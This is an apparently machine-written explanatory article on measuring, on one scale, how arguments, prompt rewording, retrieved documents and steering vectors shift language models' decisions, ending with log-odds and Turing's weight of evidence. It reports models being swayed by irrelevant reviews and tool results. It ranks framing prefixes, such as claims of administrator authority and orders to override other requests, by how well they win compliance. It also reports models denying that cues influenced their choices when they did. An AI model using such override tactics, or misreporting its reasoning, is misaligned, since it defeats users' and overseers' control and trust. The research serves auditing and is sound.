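# Measuring on one scale how strongly different inputs move an AI model's decisions

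## The four kinds of input and the problem of comparing them

A large language model, the program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a *token*) that could come next. When the text ends in a question with fixed answers, those probabilities describe a *decision*. Inputs that can change the decision include a user's arguments, a developer's rewording of the instructions, a web page returned by a search tool, and a researcher's changes to the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers have measured the effects of all four, but mostly in units specific to one experiment, so readers can rarely tell from the published figures whether a paragraph of argument moves a model more than a bad search result does.

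An *input* is anything that someone applies at run time to move a decision. An argument, an instruction or a document is also a *context element*, a separable piece of the text the model receives. A steering vector is an input but not a context element, because it contains no words. An input's influence is the difference between the decision with the input and the decision in the *reference condition*, where the input is absent.

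### Reading a choice from answer probabilities

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested models on questions such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. An experimenter can learn the choice before the model has written anything. One pass through the network yields a probability for the token A and another for the token B. Say these are 0.54 and 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other openings, such as the first word of a refusal. Dividing by the total on the two letters gives

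$$p(A) = \frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.36} = 0.60,$$

so the decision is 60% for A and 40% for B. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, score the labels (A) and (B) this way for most of their tasks, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, do much the same with Yes and No.

The alternative is to have the model answer many times and count how often it chooses each option. Zheng and colleagues did this for the one set of tasks on which they also tested closed models. They drew ten answers per prompt, using six formats and both option orders, so each task's choice rate is calculated from 120 answers. Counting is slower and noisier, but it works without access to the probabilities.

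Dividing by the total can hide a problem, because it discards any probability that falls outside the listed options. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) checked how much they were discarding. Valid answers held practically all of the probability on two questionnaires, 98% on a card game, and 4% on a game about inflating a balloon. The balloon figure is low because the models seldom reply with a bare number, so every result for that game is based on a small share of what the models would probably have written.

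### An argument, a prompt edit, a document and a vector

The persuasive argument is the most familiar of the four inputs. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked a model multiple-choice questions, selected those it answered correctly, and then told it that a different option was right, adding an appeal to support the claim. Some types of appeal cite statistics or invoke experts, while others work on fear or guilt, for example by describing the pain that smoking causes loved ones. The model received three such messages in a row and had to answer the original question again after each. An argument can work without much reasoning. For example, in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casual but confident rebuttal from the user had a persuasion rate of 84.5%, compared with 56.1% for a rebuttal with its full reasoning attached.

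A prompt edit changes the wording of the task but not the facts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models that judge which of two responses is better. Each judged ten questions under two prompts that differed in style but not meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Rewording had less effect on the clinical choices in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), where three frontier models departed from their usual choice less than 9% of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. They also did so 3% of the time when the identical prompt was repeated, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reversing the ethical meaning of the case changed the choice far more often.

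For the retrieved document, Zheng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to find the cheapest hotel with free cancellation within ten minutes' walk of a station. While searching, it finds a review praising the lobby of a cheaper hotel that doesn't offer free cancellation. The review is irrelevant to the user's request. In a controlled version with 24 shopping tasks, reviews that praised the packaging or looks of the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points. Reviews that *criticised* the same product raised it by 17, so most of the effect came from the product being mentioned at all.

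A steering vector acts on the model's *activations*, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token and passes on to the next layer (4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model). In an early version of the technique, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a different text. A sentence beginning "I hate you because" then went on to a declaration of affection. Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds, which averages out the accidents of any one pair. Their recipe runs as follows:

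1. Take two-option questions in which one answer shows the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. Write each question out twice, once ending in each answer letter.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Average the activations over the copies that show the behaviour, and subtract the average over the contrasting copies. The result is the steering vector.
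4. When the model answers a new question, multiply the vector by a chosen number, the *steering strength*, and add it to that layer's activations at every token after the user's prompt.

In symbols, with $\bar{a}_{+}$ and $\bar{a}_{-}$ for the two averages, $h$ for the current activations and $m$ for the strength:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}, \qquad h' = h + m\,v.$$

If each token's activation had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 2) from an average of (3, 1) would give the vector (2, −1). Adding this vector at strength 0.5 would change an activation of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5), and a negative strength would push it in the opposite direction. The two copies of a question differ only in their last letter, so subtracting cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

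Steering vectors can change quite specific decisions. In 200 trials in *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a Qwen model given two documents answered from the second 51.5% of the time. A steering vector at strength +3 raised this share to 74.7% of the trials with a clear answer, and at −3 lowered it to 32.2%, while a random vector left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. Steering works much less well on some behaviours than on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes this mainly to differences in how cleanly the model's activations separate a behaviour from its opposite.

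### Why the published results do not line up

Units differ even within one kind of input. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models write arguments for both sides of fifteen court cases on which the appeal judges had split, and had other models decide. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win half the time if arguments could not sway the judge. They score a judge by how far the better advocate's win rate is from half, so a judge scores 0.25 if that advocate wins 75% of cases. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for and against government power, in points on a five-point endorsement scale. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*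 (2026) uses vectors to make an agent act on its own more often and ask the user less, and reports the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Input | Study | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Tan and colleagues | Correct answers abandoned after three messages | 51% (GPT-4o), 97% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Argument | Suttle and Lillis | Distance of an advocate's win rate from one half | 0.08 to 0.20, averaged over advocates |
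| Prompt edit | *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Points on a five-point scale | 3.10 on average in English |
| Document | Zheng and colleagues | Percentage points of choice rate | Nearly 50 in the strongest case |
| Steering vector | Turner and colleagues | Share of outputs on the target topic | Over 90%, from about 2% |
| Steering vector | *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* | Cohen's *d* at a given multiplier | 1.04 at multiplier 3 |

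Nobody could rank these rows, and supplying the missing conversion factors would not be enough, because a measure can misrepresent how far a decision moved. The flip rate, for example, is the share of cases in which the preferred answer changes. It counts a model that goes from 51% to 49% for an option but not one that goes from 95% to 55%, although the second model's decision moved twenty times as far. *Framing Matters* (2026) therefore also reports the sum of the absolute changes in the two options' probabilities (0.04 in the first case, 0.80 in the second) and keeps a separate category for large shifts that don't change the preferred answer.

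Percentage points can measure both movements, but the size of the change depends on how much room the decision had to move. In *FutureBench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini answered questions accompanied by a passage containing a false answer. Telling the model to check the passage and give it priority raised the rate at which it adopted the false answer from 34% to 87% on questions from before its training cutoff, and from 81% to 94% on questions from after the cutoff. The same prompt edit added 53 points in one case and 14 in the other. The edit may be weaker on the newer questions, but no edit could have raised the rate on those by more than 19 points.

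Multipliers are the worst for comparison because they measure the size of an intervention, not its effect. "Strength 1" also means a different intervention in each paper, because the papers apply their vectors differently. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference between averages. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, rescales the vector to length one and then adds it at three layers. Kocielnik and colleagues scale theirs by how much the model's activations normally vary along the vector's direction.

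Using the same readout for two inputs removes much of the difficulty of comparing them. Panickssery and colleagues did this for Llama 2 13B on questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and modification. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with no input, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour, and 0.83 with the steering vector at strength 1. It is fair to say that this vector moved the model a little more than this prompt did, but that result does not carry over to other behaviours. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the prompt raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.67, while the vector lowered it to 0.60.

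### Who would use a common scale

A developer who builds a retrieval system has to decide whether to spend effort on filtering documents, reordering them, or warning the model in the prompt. Reordering seems to do little. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), agents that write research reports adopted a false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when misleading pages were at the front of the search results and in 64.5% when they were at the back. Finding out whether a warning in the prompt would do more requires measuring both effects in the same unit. Auditors of agents also need to compare inputs, to learn through which channel an outsider could move the agent furthest. A court or agency choosing a model for legal decisions would want to know whether a skilled advocate moves the model more than a reworded instruction does.

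Steering researchers routinely make such comparisons. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats prompting as the baseline with which a steering method should always be compared. Fan went further and looked for an *exchange rate*, the amount of one input that produces the same shift as a given amount of another. Social scientists sometimes induce gratitude by having people write about a kindness they received. This also works on models playing survey respondents, but a vector would take less computation because the models wouldn't have to generate a whole text each. At a strength of about 2.7, the vector matched the writing task on questions about how grateful the respondent felt. For a second emotional state, a sense of lacking control, even the weakest strength tested (1.8) overshot. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the same descriptions of risk-taking as a system prompt and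 as a vector, and the prompt moved them a median of 11 times as far as the vector did at strength 1.

### What a good scale should do

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) sets the first two conditions below for a measure of persuasiveness. The other three become important when the inputs are of different kinds.

1. *Respond to small shifts.* The measure should change even when the model's top answer stays put. Nguyen and colleagues found passages that greatly raised the probability of the answer they suggested without making it the top one, and a count of flips gives those passages no credit.

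2. *Show direction.* KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is never negative. It registers that a review moved the decision but not towards which hotel.

3. *Allow effects to be added.* If two inputs have known effects, their sum should at least be a possible prediction for both together. Percentage points break this rule in the corrigibility example. The prompt added 22 points and the vector 26, so from a start of 57% the two should reach 105%. With both in place, the model reached 93%.

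4. *Need no knowledge of the input's type.* The measure should require only the answer probabilities with and without the input, so that the same arithmetic serves for a paragraph and for a vector. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work this way with messages from tools, retrieval systems, users and other agents, expressing each as a shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*).

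5. *Mean the same across tasks and models.* This concerns the unit and does not require the effects to agree. They often will not: in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text changed models' performance on individual questions, and there was almost no correlation between models in which questions it helped or harmed. The harder matter is that some models move further than others under any push at all. Kocielnik and colleagues standardised their steering strengths for every model, and still the effects on the card game spread ten times as widely in Qwen2.5-7B as in Ministral-3-8B. Vectors pointing in random directions also moved Qwen more. A shift that would be remarkable in one model may be ordinary in another.

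## The causal contrast: what the input is compared with

The simplest way to measure an input's influence is to run the same task with and without it and subtract the choice rates. This gives the *percentage-point effect*, which Zheng and colleagues write as

$$\Delta_y(e) = 100\,[\,v_y(e) - v_y(\text{NoContext})\,],$$

where $v_y(e)$ is the rate at which the model chooses option $y$ after reading the passage $e$, and NoContext is the same prompt without the passage. If the rate is 0.43 without the passage and 0.68 with it, the effect is +25 points.

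If only the passage differs between the two runs, it caused any difference in the results beyond sampling noise. Medical trials can't make this comparison on a single patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't, so they compare the averages of two groups. A language model can answer the same question under both conditions. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT simulates survey respondents, each of whom answers with and without figures on the state of the economy. Subtracting one answer from the other gives the effect for each respondent.

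### Holding everything else fixed

Changing only the input is harder than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a passage has less influence as a tool result than in a user message. In Mistral Small 3.2, accounts of failures made cautious choices 24 points more likely when presented as user documents and 14 points less likely when presented as tool responses. But the tool version also changed the passage's position and added a scripted tool call, so the difference reflects the combined effect of these changes, not the tool label alone.

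Wording causes a similar problem. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that every fact has to reach a model in some wording, so an experimenter who changes a patient's gender in a prompt also edits the text, and models react to edits. It proposes measuring how much harmless rewording changes the answer, then checking whether changing the gender changes it more.

Other accidents can only be averaged out. Many models favour one answer letter or position. Say a model takes the bolder of two actions 30% of the time when that action is listed second and 50% when it is listed first, and that after reading a passage the figures are 45% and 75%. The average rises from 40% to 60%, an effect of 20 points, but an experimenter who used only one order would have reported 15 or 25. Zheng and colleagues give every task ($t$), prompt format ($f$) and answer order ($o$) equal weight:

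$$R = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{6}\sum_{f=1}^{6}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{o=1}^{2}\frac{k_{tfo}}{10}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, and $k_{tfo}$ is the number of times the model chose the bolder action in its ten answers to a prompt. The effect is $R$ with the passage minus $R$ without it.

The formats made a large difference. Across the five open models, accounts of failures lowered the rate of bolder choices by 8.5 points when the options had plain letters and the prompt had no instruction to answer only with a letter. With bracketed letters and that instruction in the question, the drop was 24.4 points. The average over six formats is steadier than either figure, but it still depends on which six were used. The study's confidence intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of formats or models.

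### Eight models and 24 decisions

The main experiment of Zheng and colleagues uses 24 everyday decisions in organisations, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre can try a new folding sequence for greeting cards on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Before the question, the model reads an invented insurer's digest about workshops and repair depots. In the negative version, new procedures looked fine at first and then failed when repeated. In the positive version, the procedures stayed reliable. Neither version mentions greeting cards, and both include a statement that the records are not recommendations for any particular workplace.

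| Model | Less cautious choices without a passage (%) | Effect of failures (points) | Effect of successes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9 | −0.1 | +19.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7 | −5.0 | +24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6 | −14.9 | +24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2 | −31.4 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9 | −19.1 | +26.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | −49.9 | +17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7 | −36.0 | +36.0 |
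| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8 | −40.1 | +42.0 |
| Average | 43.4 | −24.6 | +25.3 |

All eight models preferred the cautious option after reading about failures and the bolder one after reading about successes. The average effects of failures and successes are almost equal in size, but this is a coincidence of which models were tested, because Gemma moved only after successes and Sol mostly after failures. Sol's effect of −49.9 points could hardly have been larger, since it took the model's rate of choosing the bolder option down to 0.5%. Log-odds would remove this limit. The three closed models moved much further after failures than the five open ones (42 points on average, against 14). Effects also varied a lot between tasks, and the 95% interval for the average effect of failures runs from −36 to −14 points.

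Because an effect is a difference, it can shrink when only the reference condition changes. Zheng and colleagues added a sentence telling the five open models to evaluate external information critically, and the effect of reading about failures fell from −14.1 to −8.9 points. The effect shrank because the added sentence lowered the rate of bolder choices more without a passage (from 42.7% to 34.2%) than with one (from 28.6% to 25.4%). This can look like a 37% drop in susceptibility, even though the models that read about failures became slightly more cautious. Zheng and colleagues call this *baseline-induced pseudo-robustness*. Readers can detect it only if a report gives the underlying rates as well as the effect.

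### Nothing added, neutral text or the opposite opinion

So far the reference condition has been the bare task. Adding a passage to it lengthens the prompt and raises a topic, as well as favouring one side. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of favouring one side needs a reference that also has the added length and the topic.

Zheng and colleagues tried several references on 15 preference tasks about housing, energy and working arrangements. For each task they found a real Reddit comment supporting each option, a neutral comment on the same topic and a neutral comment on something else, such as baking or astronomy. On the work tasks, the neutral comments on the topic raised the preference for remote work by 7.87 points. (The interval runs from −2.19 to 16.61, so this may be chance, but it changes the estimates all the same.)

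| Reference condition | Effect of pro-remote opinion (points) | Effect of pro-office opinion (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | +20.0 | +7.8 | 27.8 |
| Neutral text, other topic | +18.3 | +9.5 | 27.8 |
| Neutral text, same topic | +12.2 | +15.7 | 27.8 |

Each effect is measured as movement towards the option that the opinion supports. The pro-remote comments look two and a half times as strong as the pro-office ones when the reference is a prompt with nothing added, but the pro-office comments look stronger when the reference is neutral text on the same topic, even though the models' answers to the opinions are the same in every row.

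The sum doesn't change because the reference cancels out. With $q$ for the probability of choosing remote work, and 0 for whichever reference the experimenter picks,

$$[\,q(\text{remote}) - q(0)\,] + [\,q(0) - q(\text{office})\,] = q(\text{remote}) - q(\text{office}).$$

The effect of swapping one opinion for its opposite can therefore be measured without a reference text. It was 55.5 points for housing, 39.9 for energy and 27.8 for work. This measure also tests safeguards better, because a shifting baseline can't distort it. A reminder to stay objective reduced the effect by only 15% to 20% in each topic. The drawback is that the measure can't show how much each opinion contributed.

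Another option is to compare the input with a *placebo*, a text of similar length and form but unrelated content. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tested a model that does worse when it reads several candidate solutions to a problem before answering than when it solves the problem afresh. Solutions of similar length to *unrelated* problems caused much of the same loss, and the difference between real and unrelated candidates was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the only reference had been an empty prompt, the loss could easily have been attributed to the content of the candidates. But the placebo also influenced the model's answers, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers it produced matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

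A random vector of the same length can serve as the placebo for a steering vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering vector with five such random vectors, using the same answer labels. On a standardised scale, the steering vectors' average effect beyond the random ones was 4.94, and it ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which random draw was the control. With the answers reversed, the average was zero. A study that tested only one arrangement of the answers could therefore have reported either a strong effect or no effect.

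### Changing one feature of a passage

An experimenter can also compare two versions of an input that differ in a single feature. The irrelevant reviews in the shopping tasks of Zheng and colleagues have two such features, which product the review is about and whether it praises or criticises. In one task the shopper needs the cheapest charger that supplies at least 65 watts. The correct one costs A$49, while its rival costs A$44 but supplies only 60 watts. Without reviews, the five open models gave the wrong product a probability of 9.1% on average. Reviews of the wrong product raised that probability whether they praised or criticised, as noted earlier, but reviews of the correct one hardly changed it:

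| Reviewed product | Praise (points) | Criticism (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct product | +0.15 | +2.40 |
| Wrong product | +19.24 | +17.10 |

Switching the reviewed product from the correct one to the wrong one had an effect of 16.89 points, calculated by averaging each row and subtracting. Replacing criticism with praise raised the reviewed product's probability by only 2.19 points. An audit that compared good reviews with bad ones but never tested the model without reviews would have found the small effect of sentiment and missed the much larger effect of mentioning the product. It's less clear whether a mention helps every product, because the correct one already had a probability of about 91% and little room to gain.

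The false-claim task varies the question instead of the passage. The same five models accept or reject nine false statements about wind energy, such as the claim that turbine gearboxes need new oil every 500 hours. The passages never mention wind energy. For the oil claim, the passage describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needs frequent complete oil changes. After the models read these passages, their acceptance of the false statements rose from 13.7% to 28.2%.

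To check whether reading any story makes a model more inclined to accept whatever comes next, Zheng and colleagues put the same passages before nine true statements, such as that geared turbines require lubricating oil. Acceptance went from 88.6% to 88.8%. This counts against a general tendency to accept, although the true statements had less room to rise. But the passages also parallel the false claims in a way they don't parallel the true ones. The design has no passage about a sawmill whose gearbox needs nothing unusual, so it can't separate the effect of the analogy from the effect of reading about machinery.

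### The same cue in both directions

A test with a single cue can go wrong even when its reference condition is sound. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) therefore run every question three times: with no cue, with a cue for option A, and with the same cue for option B. Their main task asks which of two groups to save from death, for example six old people or five young ones. They vary the group sizes from one to ten, swap the order of the options, and ask each question eight times. They also use BBQ, a set of questions that probe social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral dilemmas. The seven kinds of cue include a survey result, a stated user preference, an emotional appeal, a role for the model to play, and three worked examples that all favour one group.

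Across five model families, a cue changed the choice rate by an average of 15.0 points in the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. These are averages of absolute changes, which chance alone would make greater than zero, so the researchers also repeated the runs without a cue. The rates then drifted by 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points respectively. In an extreme case on BBQ, one sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would do changed how often DeepSeek V3.2 chose the older person from 47% without a cue to 2% or 95%, depending on the group the sentence named.

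GPT-5.2 gave the best demonstration of why both directions are necessary. Without a cue and with reasoning off, it saved the old in 42% of cases. When the user expressed a preference for saving the young, this fell to 11%. When the user expressed a preference for saving the *old*, it fell to 26%. An auditor who tried only the first sentence would conclude that GPT-5.2 does what users want, and one who tried only the second would conclude that it does the opposite. With all three rates, the auditor can separate two effects:

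$$\text{gap} = 26 - 11 = 15, \qquad \text{shared shift} = \frac{11 + 26}{2} - 42 = -23.5.$$

Naming the old instead of the young made a difference of 15 points in the expected direction. Expressing either preference also moved the model 23.5 points towards the young. The gap between opposites worked well for the Reddit opinions, but here it would have missed this larger effect, so an audit also needs a run without a cue. The pattern held under ten rewordings, including capitals, typos and the passive voice. In every case, the sentence in favour of the old made GPT-5.2 save the young more often than it did without a cue.

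Blandfort and colleagues call it a *backfire* when a cue moves the choice away from the option it favours. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% were backfires in the life-saving task, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. Opposing cues can both backfire instead of shifting the choice in the same direction. In a small pilot on visa applications, GPT-5.2 put applicants from a Christian parish first in 89% of comparisons. A note that the office had usually prioritised these applicants lowered the rate to 11%, while a note that it had usually prioritised applicants from an Islamic centre raised the rate from 89% to 98%. Both cues backfired, and the gap between them is −87 points (11% minus 98%).

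Paired cues also reveal leanings in models that look impartial. In the life-saving task, 135 conditions had a rate without a cue that was not detectably different from 50%. In 44% of these, the two cues moved the model by significantly different amounts. On BBQ, the same was true of 39% of such conditions, or 29% after correcting for multiple tests, but there were only 28 of them. In the life-saving task, Grok 4.1 Fast had no detectable preference between men and women without a cue. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time.

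Irrelevant sentences used as placebos can also shift a model's choices. Most models reacted much less to them than to the real cues, but Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning shifted more after a survey on which group listens to more jazz than after the real survey on whom to save. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 shifted about 11 points away from saving the poor when the prompt ended with an incorrect sum. Asking the model whether a cue affected it can't replace the second run. In 78% of the significant backfire trials that the researchers followed up, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

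### Instructions that contradict each other

Adding that a request is urgent can't raise the compliance rate much if the model already follows the request nearly every time. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, avoid this problem by giving the model two harmless instructions that contradict each other, such as to summarise the benefits of renewable energy using only bullet points and to summarise them in one paragraph without bullet points. They wrote 50 such pairs. They add a prefix to the start of one instruction to frame the request without changing the task, such as a claim to be the system administrator or a reminder of a past favour. The 400 prefixes average eight words and fall into 13 strategies. Another model then judges whether the response follows the framed instruction, the other one, both or neither.

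Without a prefix, the five models tried to satisfy both instructions 87% of the time and followed only the second one 3.8% of the time, so a prefix could greatly increase how often they favor one instruction over the other.

In a trial run, prefixes on the first instruction all produced similar results, but when the prefix was on the second instruction, the variance in compliance was about nine times as large (0.0499 against 0.0054). Geng and colleagues therefore always put the prefix on the second instruction, and swap which instruction comes second. Letting the prefix's position vary would have mixed the effect of framing with the effect of coming last, which can be strong by itself. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that, in realistic contexts, models followed the later of two conflicting instructions more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and mode.

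Holding the position constant doesn't remove its influence. As another baseline, the researchers put nonsense text (*lorem ipsum*) of similar length where the prefix would go. The table gives the share of responses that followed only the second instruction.

| Model | No prefix (%) | Nonsense (%) | Framing prefix (%) | Effect against no prefix (points) | Effect against nonsense (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
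| Qwen3-235B | 2.0 | 42.1 | 63.7 | +61.7 | +21.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0 | 42.1 | 60.1 | +58.1 | +18.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.0 | 21.3 | 44.3 | +41.3 | +23.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 40.0 | +38.0 | +28.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0 | 14.2 | 26.6 | +16.6 | +12.4 |

Qwen3-235B looks far more susceptible to framing than Kimi-K2 when the baseline is no prefix, but it is less susceptible when the baseline is a nonsense prefix. Most of the Qwen models' shift came from having *any* text in front of the second instruction. The nonsense also had effects of its own. The Qwen models sometimes used it as a heading, and Mistral-7B followed the *first* instruction 58% of the time, up from 9%. Framing prefixes had a stronger effect than nonsense in all five models, so their meaning has an effect, but the measured size of that effect depends on how each model handles the nonsense.

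The models agreed much more closely on which strategies work best. Reminders of past favours, claims of authority over the model and direct orders to override other requests came out near the top, while hypothetical framings and appeals to what others do came out near the bottom. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.84 for the five models and 0.92 without Mistral-7B. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.62 to 0.99, with wide intervals because there are only 13 strategies to rank. Success rates still differed between models, with reminders of past favours working 80% of the time on Qwen3-Next-80B and 42% on Mistral-7B. The choice of no prefix or nonsense as the reference does not affect the agreement in rankings, because either one subtracts the same number from all 13 of a model's rates and leaves their order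 unchanged.

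## Log-odds as a unit of influence

Percentage points run out of room near 0% and 100%, and no choice of reference condition can fix that. Odds give more room. The *odds* of an option are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, *p*/(1−*p*), so 50% means odds of 1, 80% means odds of 4, and 20% means odds of 1/4. The natural logarithm of the odds is the *log-odds*, or *logit*. It is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. If an option has probability $p_0$ in the reference condition and $p_1$ with the input, the *log-odds shift* is

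$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Log-odds are measured here in *nats*, and a shift of $\Delta$ nats multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta}$. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) uses the logit to compare how different kinds of load affect a model's accuracy, because every contribution can then be read as a factor that multiplies the odds.

### Bayes' rule and the weight of evidence

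Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after someone sees evidence $E$. Writing the rule once for $H$ and once for its negation $\bar{H}$, then dividing, gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\bar{H}\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar{H})}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \bar{H})}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

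$$\text{posterior log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \ln(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

So for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the log-odds shift equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever they believed beforehand.

Turing (2015) explains this with made-up mortality figures in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that remained secret for decades. One man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of these men die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men. Learning that a man died in bed therefore multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3, from 1/4 to 2/3, and the probability rises from 20% to 40%. Turing then adds that the man's father died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor.

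| Fact | Odds multiplied by | Decibans | Nats | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2.67 | 4.3 | 0.98 | 40.0% |
| Father died of heart failure | 2.40 | 3.8 | 0.88 | 37.5% |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 10 | 10.0 | 2.30 | 71.4% |
| All three | 64 | 18.1 | 4.16 | 94.1% |

Adding the separate effects of 20, 17.5 and 51.4 percentage points would take the probability to 109%. The effects can be added in log-odds, where they total 4.16 and raise the starting value of −1.39 to 2.77, which is odds of 16 to 1.

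This works because Turing assumes the facts are independent among men who die of heart failure, and also among men who don't. Within each group, the probability of finding all three facts is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add. If men with bad hearts had moved their beds downstairs because they expected to die in them, two of the facts would partly repeat each other and the sum would be too large.

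I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, later described this work in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Good explains that the codebreakers entered their scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so Turing named the unit the *ban*. A ban multiplies the odds by ten, and a *deciban* is a tenth of a ban. Turing's "natural ban", now called the nat, is worth 4.34 decibans. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the *weight of evidence*, a phrase the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used in 1878, and thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change people could perceive. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) cites research in which people's expressed confidence was proportional to log-odds, which gives some support to the idea that log-odds suit human judgement.

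In *Weight of Evidence*, Good derives the log-odds measure from a few requirements. The weight of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation, and the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. These requirements make the weight a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add, the function has to be a logarithm, of any base. Good rejects the difference in probabilities as a measure because the same 25-point rise would take a hypothesis from 50% to 75%, from 75% to certainty, or from 90% to an impossible 115%.

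### Do a model's shifts add?

In the corrigibility test on Llama 2, adding log-odds predicts the combined effect of the prompt and the vector much better than adding percentage points, which gave 105%. The prompt alone moved the model by 1.04 nats (from 57% to 79%), and the vector alone moved it by 1.30 (from 57% to 83%). Adding both to the starting log-odds of 0.28 gives 2.63, or 93.3%, and the model reached 93%. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar example with text inputs, in which removing two sentences from a model's context changed the log-odds of its response by nearly the sum of their separate effects.

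But nothing guarantees this, and it sometimes clearly fails. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of biology experiments one at a time and asked for the probability of a hypothesis after each. When Qwen3-30B-A3B answered without reasoning, the combined shift from one supporting and one refuting result differed from the sum of their separate shifts by 7.54 decibans, or 1.7 nats. Training the model with a reward for accurate probabilities reduced the discrepancy to below 1 deciban. In the arithmetic tests of Kawada and Kellis, two different but agreeing messages together moved models by less than the sum of their separate shifts. The shortfall was 0.39 to 0.71 nats per nat of the first message's shift, depending on the model.

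### Three ways to multiply the odds by four

Multiplying the odds by four raises the log-odds by $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats, or about 6 decibans. The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Shift (nats) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 7.5% | 0.020 → 0.082 | −3.89 → −2.51 | 1.386 | 5.5 |
| 20% → 50% | 0.25 → 1 | −1.39 → 0 | 1.386 | 30 |
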